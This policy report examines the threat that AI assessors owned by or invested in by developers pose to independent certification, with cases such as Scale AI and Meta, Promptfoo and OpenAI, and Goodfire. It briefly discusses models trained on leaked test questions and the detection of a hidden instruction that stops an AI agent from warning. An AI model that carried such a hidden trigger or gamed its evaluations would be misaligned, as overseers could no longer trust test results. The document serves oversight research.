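# Assessors in the same corporate group as AI developers: the threat to independent certification

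## What does it mean for an assessor to be affiliated with an AI developer?

In AI certification, an outside body checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, against written requirements and issues a certificate if the requirements are met. Those who cannot do the checking themselves, such as a hospital buying diagnostic software or an insurer pricing a policy, rely on the body's judgement. That judgement is most valuable to them when the body gains nothing from a pass. Assessor is the general word for any such body, whether it audits, tests, evaluates or certifies.

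An affiliated assessor belongs to the same corporate group as the developer it assesses. Either one controls the other, or the same owner controls both. That owner may profit when the developer passes and lose money when it fails.

Demand for outside assessment is growing. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, described a wave of industry appeals, state laws, federal bills and executive action in favour of it in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some proposals call for audits of particular uses of AI, others for private verification organisations that certify models, and others for assessors who work inside AI companies. CDT warned that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Britain's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024 and was worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added, according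 to the UK technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025). Specialist third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market.

### Who takes part, and what they judge

A developer that wants a certificate applies to a certification body, which sends auditors, reviews their findings and decides whether to grant it. An accreditation body, usually a national one, confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial. In November 2025, for example, the testing company DEKRA (2025) announced that ANAB, a US accreditation body, had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A developer can now seek certification from DEKRA, and the developer's customers can rely on the certificate without sending their own auditors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes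 the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, does not issue certificates itself, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment*.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors who certify a management system examine how the company handles risk. They do not vouch for any particular model, so a company with a valid certificate can still release a bad one. Product certification, by contrast, covers the product itself. ISO has separate rulebooks for the two and uses "audit" for processes and "evaluate" for products. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic auditing* that the research literature mostly ignores this difference.

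*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes model evaluation as empirical work on a model's safety, capabilities and risks, using methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking the model to find its failures). An evaluation can end in a report without a certificate. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit that tests the models, verifies the company's specific claims about them and examines the company as a whole, with access to non-public information. It also recommends that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors. The lack of one matters here because an accreditation body is the natural outsider to ask certifiers about their ownership.

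### First, second and third parties

Standards writers sort assessments by who carries them out. ISO (2020) defines the terms roughly as follows.

- In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object, or is itself the object, does the assessing. A developer that tests its own model is the plain case.
- In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the object does it, for example a bank that examines a model before buying access.
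- In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

In ISO's vocabulary, only third-party work can lead to certification. A first party that vouches for itself makes a declaration instead. ISO (2025) also describes the certification of AI management systems as a third-party activity.

First-party assessment has advantages. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that a developer has access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was then more mature than independent evaluation. But the agency thought organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, and judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient.

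An assessor that is the developer's subsidiary is easy to classify. ISO notes that work by an external body still counts as first-party if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. A testing company that the developer owns and directs therefore does first-party work, even if it operates under a different name.

A sister company, which answers to the same parent as the developer, is much harder to classify. The developer does not control it, so on a literal reading it is independent of the developer. But ISO lists owners of the object and investors in it as examples of first parties, and a sister company acting for the common parent resembles one of these. Benbouzid and colleagues instead treat an audit by "a member of a related organisation" as second-party and warn that it may involve a conflict of interest. That fits poorly with ISO's definition of a second party, since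 a sister company need not use the developer's product. Teaching material from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a toy-testing laboratory that neither the toymaker nor the buyer owns. A laboratory owned by the toymaker's parent would also fit that description.

The scheme describes a seller, a buyer and an outsider, but a company that shares the seller's owner does not clearly fit any of these roles. Whether such a company may certify therefore depends on the detailed wording of the accreditation standards.

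### Control, and the companies it connects

Control is the power to decide a company's policy and appointments. Under US securities law, this power can come from voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise" (SEC, *Definitions of terms*, 2011), so it does not require a majority of the shares. An investor with 30 per cent of an assessor's shares and a contractual right to name most of its directors would control it. A company that controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary. Two subsidiaries of one parent are sister companies.

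Control also passes down a chain. The US competition regulator, the FTC, gives the example of a corporation A that holds all of B, which holds 75 per cent of C. A is the ultimate parent of C although it owns no C shares directly. In another FTC example, P and Q each own half of R, and both are its ultimate parents. An assessor set up as an equal joint venture between a developer's parent and an accounting firm would therefore belong to both groups. The FTC also gives an example in which the ultimate parent is a person. A founder who separately controls a developer and an assessor makes them sister companies, even with no holding company above them.

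Companies in a business group can own shares in one another without having a common controlling owner. A chaebol is a Korean group, often spread over many unrelated industries, that a family controls through linked shareholdings. A certifier in the same chaebol as an AI developer would be the developer's sister company. A keiretsu is a Japanese network of firms that hold small stakes in one another, trade with one another and often borrow from the same main bank, without one controlling owner. A certifier and a developer in the same keiretsu might have no common parent and be linked only by minority shareholdings, loans and orders, so a test of affiliation based on control would miss the connection.

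For this reason, some rules cover more than control. The UK's audit rules, in the APB's *Ethical Standards Glossary* (2010), count an investor as an affiliate of the audited company if the investor has significant influence over the company and the stake is material to the investor. They are narrower than the American definition on sister companies, which they include only if both the sister and the audited company are material to the parent. Here "affiliated" means a tie of control, and "ownership tie" also covers weaker holdings.

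The table runs from the strongest tie to the weakest. All the companies in it are invented.

| Tie | Illustration | Who controls the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of the developer | A developer's own safety team tests a new model and approves its release. | The developer |
| Subsidiary | A developer buys a testing firm, keeps the firm's name and gives it the next model to assess. | The developer |
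| Sister company | A conglomerate owns an AI laboratory and a certification company, and the second certifies the first. | The common parent |
| Minority stake | A developer owns 15 per cent of the firm that audits it. | Neither the developer nor its parent |
| Shared investor | One venture fund holds a tenth of a developer and a fifth of its assessor. | Neither the developer nor the fund |
| Competitor's stake | A rival developer owns a quarter of the assessor. | Neither developer |

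This ranking is based on the power to give the assessor orders, which can differ from the incentive to influence its verdict. A fund with most of its money in one AI developer may care more about a verdict than a conglomerate for which the AI laboratory is a sideline. The competitor's stake comes last because it gives the developer under review and its owners no power over the assessor. The developer may still like this arrangement least, since the rival gains from a harsh verdict and would control the assessor if it bought a majority.

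An assessor or its staff can also hold a minority stake in the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would be asked to judge, and that excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit, while other members of the team should disclose theirs. Indirect holdings are even harder to judge, because anyone with an index fund may own a small share of several AI developers.

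### Payment and advice are different problems

People who worry about captured assessors are usually worried that the developer pays the assessor, not that the two belong to the same corporate group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classifies auditors by who hires them. An external auditor is an independent party that the audited organisation hires, while a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, is one it does not hire. (ISO would call both third parties if they were independent, so "third party" has two meanings in this literature.) The danger in hiring is that a developer can take its next contract elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues argue that fees should never depend on the result, but that an auditor may still expect future work to depend on findings that please the developer. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other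 professions often cap a client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, which could be hard to meet in a field with so few frontier developers.

Selling advice to developers is a separate threat. An assessor that helped a developer design its safety procedures and later audits them is judging its own work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats acting as both auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues call for strict boundaries between the two lines of business.

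Both problems have fairly direct remedies, at least in principle. Someone other than the developer can choose and pay the assessor, and the assessor can stop selling advice. Neither step removes an affiliation. If a public fund commissioned every assessment at a flat fee and the certification company in the table gave up consulting, the conglomerate would still appoint that company's directors, set its budget, and lose money if the laboratory's launch slipped. Finding other clients wouldn't help the certification company much either. If it stopped certifying its sister company and certified rival laboratories instead, it would be assessing its owner's competitors while remaining under the owner's full control. The affiliation ends when the conglomerate sells one of the two companies.

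An assessor can also face several of these threats at once. A subsidiary that audits its parent will often be paid by the parent too, and may have helped to write the procedures it examines. A firm that shares no owner with any developer can still earn nearly all its income from one. It can also depend on a developer for computing power and model access, and Adan and colleagues count undue influence from whoever supplies these as a separate threat to independent evaluation.

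### Independence and impartiality

Independence, in ISO's sense, is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It concerns the assessor's structure, and an outsider with good enough ownership records can check it before the assessor has done any work. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, and concerns the assessor's conduct. An assessor can have one without the other. A firm with no ties to anyone can be careless or prejudiced, and a certification company can fail a sister company's product because it deserved to fail.

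ISO introduces some ambiguity by adding that objectivity can mean freedom from bias or freedom from conflicts of interest. Under the second meaning, an affiliated assessor with a stake in the result is partial before the assessment begins. The first meaning is more useful here because it leaves open whether common ownership changes verdicts, a question that evidence can help answer.

An affiliated assessor may well judge honestly, and it may even know more than an outside assessor would if the group shares information freely. But buyers and others who rely on the result can rarely see how the auditors weighed a doubtful test. They can look up who owns the certifier, but they can't tell from a pass whether it judged honestly or favored the developer.

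## How can a shared owner change an assessor's verdict?

A parent company can order its assessor to pass a sister company's product. It can also influence the verdict through the assessor's budget, its staff's careers or what it agrees to test. Sometimes staff soften a verdict without being asked. AI assessment is too new to have produced much evidence of how this happens, so most of what follows comes from company auditing, aviation and nuclear power.

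### From direct orders to self-censorship

Internal auditors check their own employer, so managers have roughly the power over them that a parent company has over an assessor it owns. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Nearly 55 per cent said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). In a survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries, 23 per cent reported pressure to suppress or significantly change findings, and another 11 per cent preferred not to answer, according to the National Law Review's *Report Underscores Importance of Whistleblower Rewards and Protections for Internal Auditors* (2016). Heads of audit deal directly with top management,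 which may explain part of the difference between the two surveys. Neither figure shows how often the auditors gave in.

According to the trade publication CFO, 87 per cent of the heads of audit who reported such pressure named the chief executive, chief financial officer or chief operating officer as a source. But 18 per cent named the board or its audit committee, which should protect auditors from management.

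South Korea's nuclear parts scandal seems to include a direct order. The reactor operator KHNP needed cables that had passed a safety test. Only two of six further samples from the manufacturer passed, and those two had skipped the radiation exposure required before the test. According to an account quoted by the campaign group WISE International (2020), KHNP then told the engineering company KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable, and the companies involved agreed to alter the reports. Power Magazine notes that KHNP is a subsidiary of the power company KEPCO, and KEPCO E&C shares the KEPCO name. But KHNP was also the customer, so we can't separate the influence of a corporate group from that of a buyer in this case. Those indicted in the wider scandal included a former KHNP chief executive and a KEPCO vice president, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery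 scandal*. Investigators identified 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents at 20 reactors, or just over 1%, so a customer who spot-checked a few certificates would probably have found none.

If a parent company orders an assessor to change a verdict, the order can leave a written record, such as an email. A budget cut is easier to defend because the parent can always find a respectable reason for it. Rittenberg and Miller found that cuts to audit staff and budgets were among the subtler forms of pressure. Bonuses can also influence a verdict, even if the parent makes no decision about the assessor. If they depend on group profit, everyone at a certification company earns a little more when the group's AI laboratory launches on time. Including safety in the bonus scheme may do little to offset this. *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024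 expert panel review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the product safety measure made up only about 4 per cent of Boeing's 2022 annual incentive award.

The same panel looked at the careers of more than 1,000 Boeing employees who carry out inspections and approvals on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who goes on furlough first. These employees work inside the manufacturer, which is a closer tie than that between sister companies, but in a group an auditor's next promotion may be to a job at the laboratory under audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. A group could get round a badly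 worded rule if the parent employs everyone and lends staff to its subsidiaries, because a move from the certifier to the laboratory would then involve no change of employer.

In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial auditors and other outside monitors. They found that monitors tend to be more lenient towards firms they have dealt with for a long time and firms to which they could sell other services. Sister companies often have both kinds of relationship with each other.

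A parent can also restrict what the assessor examines, without changing the findings. In Rittenberg and Miller's survey, 49 per cent of audit heads had been told to stay out of high-risk areas, almost as many as had been told to change a finding. An AI group might ask its certifier to examine the laboratory's management procedures but not the new model, or to test the model only with its safeguards switched on. Everything in the resulting report could still be true. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined. They want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and widen the inquiry during the audit.

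Information that leaks from the assessor to the developer can spoil a test even if nobody alters the result. Brundage and colleagues want developers to be unable to watch the tests or train on the questions, since a model that has practised on the questions will score higher than it should. Two companies that share an IT department or a head of technology may struggle to prevent such leaks. The assessor's staff could then report the score accurately, but it would be a poor measure of the model.

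Self-censorship is the hardest channel to detect, because nobody gives an order that an investigator could find. The Boeing panel learned that managers who decided on pay and promotion might also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company, and that some employees hesitated to report concerns for fear of retaliation. The audit surveys may show something similar. Of the staff auditors who felt pressure, 44 per cent said that it came mainly from within the audit department, as CFO reported. Perhaps their superiors had guessed what management wanted and passed it down, although the data do not show why.

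But common ownership does not always produce bias. DellaVigna and Hermle (2017), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, studied film reviews in media outlets owned by the same conglomerate as a film studio. News Corp's outlets gave higher ratings to films from their sister studio, 20th Century Fox, than to films from other studios, but the difference disappeared when the economists used individual ratings from online platforms to allow for the reviewers' tastes. They could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, in every thirteen films. They also found no sign that the outlets chose which films to review in a way that favoured the studio.

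They offer three possible explanations: the outlets valued their reputation, the conglomerates' organisation protected the reviewers, or biased reviews brought in too little to be worthwhile. The last may not apply to AI, because one review rarely determines whether a film succeeds, whereas a developer that needs a certificate to sell its product depends heavily on one verdict.

### When would the owner want a false pass?

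A simple model helps show when the temptation is strong. Its numbers are invented, and amounts are in millions of any currency.

Suppose that an AI system deserves to fail. A false pass would gain the developer an amount G, for example through an earlier launch. With probability p the truth comes out, and the assessor then loses L in clients, fines and damages. The owner controls both companies and has a cash-flow share of d in the developer and a in the assessor, meaning that these fractions of each company's gains and losses fall on the owner. The owner profits from the false pass if

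dG > paL.

Let d = 0.30, a = 0.60, G = 100, L = 150 and p = 0.2. The owner's gain is dG = 0.30 × 100 = 30, and its expected loss is paL = 0.2 × 0.60 × 150 = 18. The gain is larger, so the owner wants the assessor to give a pass.

Now take an unaffiliated assessor that would risk 5 million in future fees from the developer if it refused. It bears the whole expected loss from a false pass, which is 0.2 × 150 = 30. It compares 5 with 30 and refuses. (An assessor that depended on this one client for more than 30 million in fees would give in as well, so independence of ownership is no guarantee.)

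The developer could still try to bribe the unaffiliated assessor. The developer stands to gain 100, and the assessor would need only a little over 25, because a false pass saves the assessor 5 in fees against an expected loss of 30. But a bribe requires a secret payment, and both sides risk prosecution. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) analysed such deals between managers and auditors in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. They found that harsher punishment for the manager can make collusion more expensive to prevent, because it raises the bribe that the manager is willing to offer. A common owner doesn't need a bribe, because it already receives the developer's gain and bears the assessor's loss.

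In the model, an owner with a smaller stake in the assessor has more reason to sacrifice it, as long as the owner keeps control. With a cash-flow share of a = 0.10, the owner's expected loss falls to 3, against the same gain of 30, because the assessor's other shareholders bear nine tenths of the damage. Even certain discovery would cost the owner only 15. Such an arrangement is easy to build. An owner who holds half of a company that holds a fifth of the assessor has a cash-flow share of 0.10, and may still control the assessor if its other shareholders are small and scattered. Economists call the difference between an owner's votes and cash-flow share the control–ownership gap. They call the transfer of value between group companies for the owner's benefit tunnelling, and have studied it in business groups such as Korea's.

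A scandal at the certifier could cost the owner customers in all its other businesses, so the group has a reason to protect its name. Suppose discovery costs the owner a further R = 80. The expected loss is 0.2 × (90 + 80) = 34, which exceeds 30, so the owner prefers an honest fail.

| Who decides | Gain from a false pass | Expected loss | Preferred verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with 60 per cent of the assessor | 30 | 18 | Pass |
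| Owner with 10 per cent of the assessor | 30 | 3 | Pass |
| Unaffiliated assessor | 5 | 30 | Fail |
| Owner with 60 per cent, group's name at stake | 30 | 34 | Fail |
| Owner with 10 per cent, group's name at stake | 30 | 19 | Pass |

This reply has some evidence behind it. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of vehicle emissions tests in a US state that had handed the inspections to private firms. A firm's strictness depended partly on its other lines of business and its governance, which they explain partly by reputation and the uneven impact of government sanctions. But the reply depends heavily on the amounts involved. In the last row of the table, an owner with a tenth of the assessor would need more than 135 million of reputation at stake before an honest fail became the better choice.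 The loss of reputation would also be smaller if the certifier traded under a brand that few people connected with the group.

The model unrealistically assumes that the developer itself loses nothing if the false pass is discovered. If recalls and lawsuits cost the developer 200 million, the owner's share of that expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.30 × 200 = 12, and in the first row of the table the owner would no longer care either way. Strict liability for developers might therefore do as much good as a rule on ownership. The model also treats p as fixed, although an owner who controls both companies may be able to hide the evidence. If p fell to 0.1, the owner with 60 per cent would want the false pass again despite the 80 million at stake. The model further assumes that the owner knows the system should fail and that the auditors obey, although some of them might resign or talk to a journalist.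 Finally, it leaves out users, and the harm an unsafe system does to them affects the owner's calculation only if somebody makes the group pay for it.

### Shared tools and shared blind spots

An honest assessor can still miss what the developer missed. Sister companies may buy from the same suppliers, run the same test software and use the group's own AI model to grade results. If the developer misses a fault because of a weakness in a shared tool or supplier, the assessor is likely to miss it too.

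Let p now stand for the probability that a check misses a given fault, and suppose that it is the same for the developer's check and the assessor's. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the developer and the assessor each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault (p = 0.1), both miss it 1 per cent of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5 per cent of the time when the correlation ρ is 0.5. The assessor catches 90 per cent of the faults that got past the developer in the first case but only 45 per cent in the second, although its overall miss rate is 10 per cent in both.

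Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use this formula to argue that an audit's independence depends on its technology as well as on who controls the auditor. Extra reviewers add little if they all use the same tools. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers provide no more information than two independent ones.

Measurements on AI models suggest that 0.5 is a realistic value. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied AI judges that checked product labels for online retail, and found that errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. With p = 0.1, the formula gives joint misses of 5.8 and 4.1 per cent respectively, compared with 1 per cent if the judges were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models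 from seven families, which left the panel with about as much information as two independent judges. None of these judges was auditing an AI developer, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

Common ownership accounts for only part of the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal. On a second set, the difference was 2.2 points. Models used as graders also tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74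 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of that correlation is not specific to AI, since a surprising event makes any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

This problem depends only partly on ownership. A certifier owned by the developer's parent can use unrelated tools, while an unaffiliated firm can grade the developer's model with that same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how well each arrangement would detect and report one type of fault, a hidden instruction that stops an AI agent from raising a warning. An outside firm using the developer's model family would find and report 8.9 per cent of the faults that the developer had missed. An internal team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records would find and report 51.6 per cent. These figures depend on assumed values, including a 60 per cent chance that an internal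 team reports what it finds, and a team under heavy pressure from its owner might do far worse. Still, selling the certifier to a new owner would achieve little if the certifier kept using the group's tools.

### The case for affiliation

The best argument for an affiliated assessor is that it can see more. According to Brundage and colleagues, a thorough audit may require a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), versions without safety guardrails, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Developers have good reasons to withhold these from outsiders, since stolen weights could be very valuable and a firm that audits several AI companies might carry one company's secrets to another. A shared parent company can tell its laboratory to open the files, and it has less to fear from a leak because the information stays in the group. The assessor's staff may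 also have worked at the laboratory and so know which records are missing and which engineer to ask.

These advantages could outweigh a fairly strong correlation between the assessor's misses and the developer's. Suppose again that an affiliated assessor misses 10 per cent of faults, and that the correlation is 0.5. It would miss 55 per cent of the faults the developer overlooked. An outsider with entirely independent misses would do better if it missed fewer than 55 per cent of all faults, which one with reasonable access should manage comfortably. But an outsider that could only query the finished product through a public interface might well miss more than half of the serious problems. The sister company would then be the better inspector, provided that it reported what it found.

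That proviso is the weak point of the argument, because access gives an assessor more information but doesn't change the owner's reasons for wanting a pass. Outside assessors can also get deep access without joining the group. Companies negotiating a merger let selected people study confidential files in closed "clean rooms", and Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, along with monitored laptops, work on the developer's premises and penalties for leaks. Some of the technology is still immature. A system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

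The benefit of fewer leaks also applies only within the group. A rival developer would have more to fear from a certifier owned by a competitor's parent company than from an unaffiliated one, so an affiliated certifier may gain access to one developer and lose access to the others.

A group might keep its own assessor for everyday work and let outsiders check some of the results. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and assumed to be honest. The best contract can then include random external audits. A real group would have to find honest outsiders for this to work.

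## Which AI assessors already have ownership ties to developers?

Several companies that test AI systems have taken investment from an AI developer or agreed to sell themselves to one. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale AI, a stake it bought four months after a US government institute picked Scale to test models on its behalf. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes testing software. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now studies the models of OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. All three companies do testing or research rather than certification, so none certifies a sister company's AI.

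### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI is best known for labelling the data that developers use to train their models, but its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), also writes tests. FedScoop reported that the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's body for testing advanced models, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* dates the agreement to 10 February 2025.

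The institute and SEAL planned to write new tests together, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then bring a model to Scale, have it tested once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Taking part and sharing the results with the US institute were both voluntary, so a developer whose model did badly could keep the score from the government, whoever owned the tester. Scale AI presented the arrangement as a division of labour in which the government creates benchmarks "while independent entities conduct the technical testing". It argued that without such firms, governments would have to build their own expensive testing facilities. The announcement described a future service and named no model that Scale had tested under the agreement.

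Scale was not fully independent even in February, because it sold data to some of the developers whose models it might test and so had a commercial reason to keep them happy. If it tested a model trained on its own labels, it would also be partly checking its own work. But these are familiar problems of payment and self-review, and Scale could have dealt with them by turning down some clients.

In June 2025, Meta finalised a deal for a non-voting 49 per cent stake in Scale that valued the company at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The price was $14.3 billion, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join a new Meta team working on "superintelligence".

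Meta has a cash-flow share of nearly half in Scale but no votes, the reverse of a control–ownership gap. Under the invented amounts from the earlier model, Meta would receive the whole gain of 100 million if Scale wrongly passed one of its AI models, and would bear an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.49 × 150 = 14.7 million through its stake. Meta would therefore want the pass, but its shares would not let it order one, though a contract might. As a customer of Scale, Meta could also threaten to buy its data elsewhere, but it would bear nearly half of any resulting damage to Scale's profits.

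Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said in an interview on 1 July that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would be treated like the others, with no preferential access "to anything", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). This is the right promise to make, since early sight of test questions would be among the most useful favours Scale could do for a developer. But it comes from an interested party, and an outsider would need Scale's access records to check it. Even if the promise is kept, Meta's investment could still give Scale a motive to favour Meta in other ways.

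OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale within days of the deal. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Scale lost the work because it lost its reputation for neutrality. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI was already winding the relationship down, as Fortune (2025) reported. The work was also data supply rather than testing. A developer might reasonably worry that its orders for training data would reveal to a competitor what it was building, yet have no view on whether Scale's tests were fair.

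Public bodies continued to work with Scale. On 28 October 2025, Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute on evaluation and governance. On 28 October 2026, it published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, which had also housed the US AI Safety Institute. DualChem shows that Scale still has a role in government evaluation, but it doesn't show that Scale's 2025 appointment survived, because writing a benchmark is different from testing models on the government's behalf.

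Whoever writes a benchmark can show favouritism in choosing which questions count. An agency that runs the benchmark itself can inspect the questions and compare the results with those of other tests, which is harder to do with a verdict in a finished report. That check depends on the agency's independence. CAISSI's independence has come into question for a reason unrelated to Scale. The centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

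Government clients may soon matter more to Scale. In December 2026 the company confirmed that it had cut jobs in the team that refines models for leading AI laboratories. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) described a shift towards enterprise and government work. A company that depends on public contracts has more to lose if it is caught favouring its largest shareholder. None of the events since June 2025 is evidence that Scale has done so.

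### Promptfoo and OpenAI

OpenAI went further than Meta's investment by agreeing to buy all of Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions. The companies did not disclose the price. Promptfoo began in 2024 as an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour, and later added a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Its software looks for weaknesses such as data leaks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use Promptfoo, according to OpenAI (2026).

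Promptfoo supplies testing software and normally leaves the verdict to the customer, whose own engineers run the tests and decide what to do about the results. When a bank uses the software to examine a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, the bank carries out a second-party assessment. After the purchase, OpenAI makes both the model and the software used to test it. The bank's own interest in finding faults is a real protection, but the bank can only act on the faults that the software reports.

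OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's software into Frontier, its platform on which companies create and run AI agents. Security testing would become a standard part of the platform, with reports that help customers document their tests and meet compliance requirements. This could easily improve safety. Many businesses that would never have bought a separate testing tool will now have one, and the people who write the tests will presumably learn more about how OpenAI's agents work. Promptfoo's chief executive, Ian Webster, said that joining OpenAI would let the company speed up its work. In their published statements, both companies discuss security and reach but not how the tool will treat competitors' models.

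The deal affects certification through the compliance reports. Suppose a customer asks a certification body to certify its AI management system, and offers Frontier's test reports as evidence that it checks its agents properly. Even if the certification body shares no owner with OpenAI and has no dealings with it, part of its decision would rest on a tool OpenAI owns. Checking the certification body's shareholders would not reveal this.

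OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project, so outsiders can check the published tests by reading them and rerunning them on their own machines. They may find it harder to notice slower forms of influence. For example, a newly discovered weakness in OpenAI's models might take a few months longer to enter the standard tests than one in another developer's models. A careful auditor could guard against this by asking for results from a second tool. The purchase makes such influence possible, but no one has caught OpenAI or Promptfoo exercising it.

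### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks to find out how they produce their answers. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire's announcement, gives no figure for Anthropic's investment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the investment by calling interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable.

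Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 Series A, its first direct investment in another company. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round, and one of its partners joined Goodfire's board, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Menlo had backed Goodfire at an earlier stage through a fund it runs jointly with Anthropic.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, outside organisations that work inside the company with access to internal material. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols.

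Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has thus invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a code for evaluators. The code would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement on that ground. Bak-Coleman is careful not to claim more than the public announcements establish, which is that Anthropic invested and that OpenAI and Goodfire have an agreement. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The board seat in Menlo's announcement belongs to Menlo, whose partner is not obliged to vote as Anthropic would like just because Menlo runs a fund with Anthropic.

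The order of events also makes a sinister explanation less likely. Anthropic invested in Goodfire long before OpenAI appointed it, and OpenAI could have read about the investment on Goodfire's website. If OpenAI knew, it presumably thought Goodfire's expertise was worth the risk.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The two companies talked repeatedly during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer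 down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The sale would have given OpenAI ownership of one of its own assessors and turned Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models into first-party assessment.

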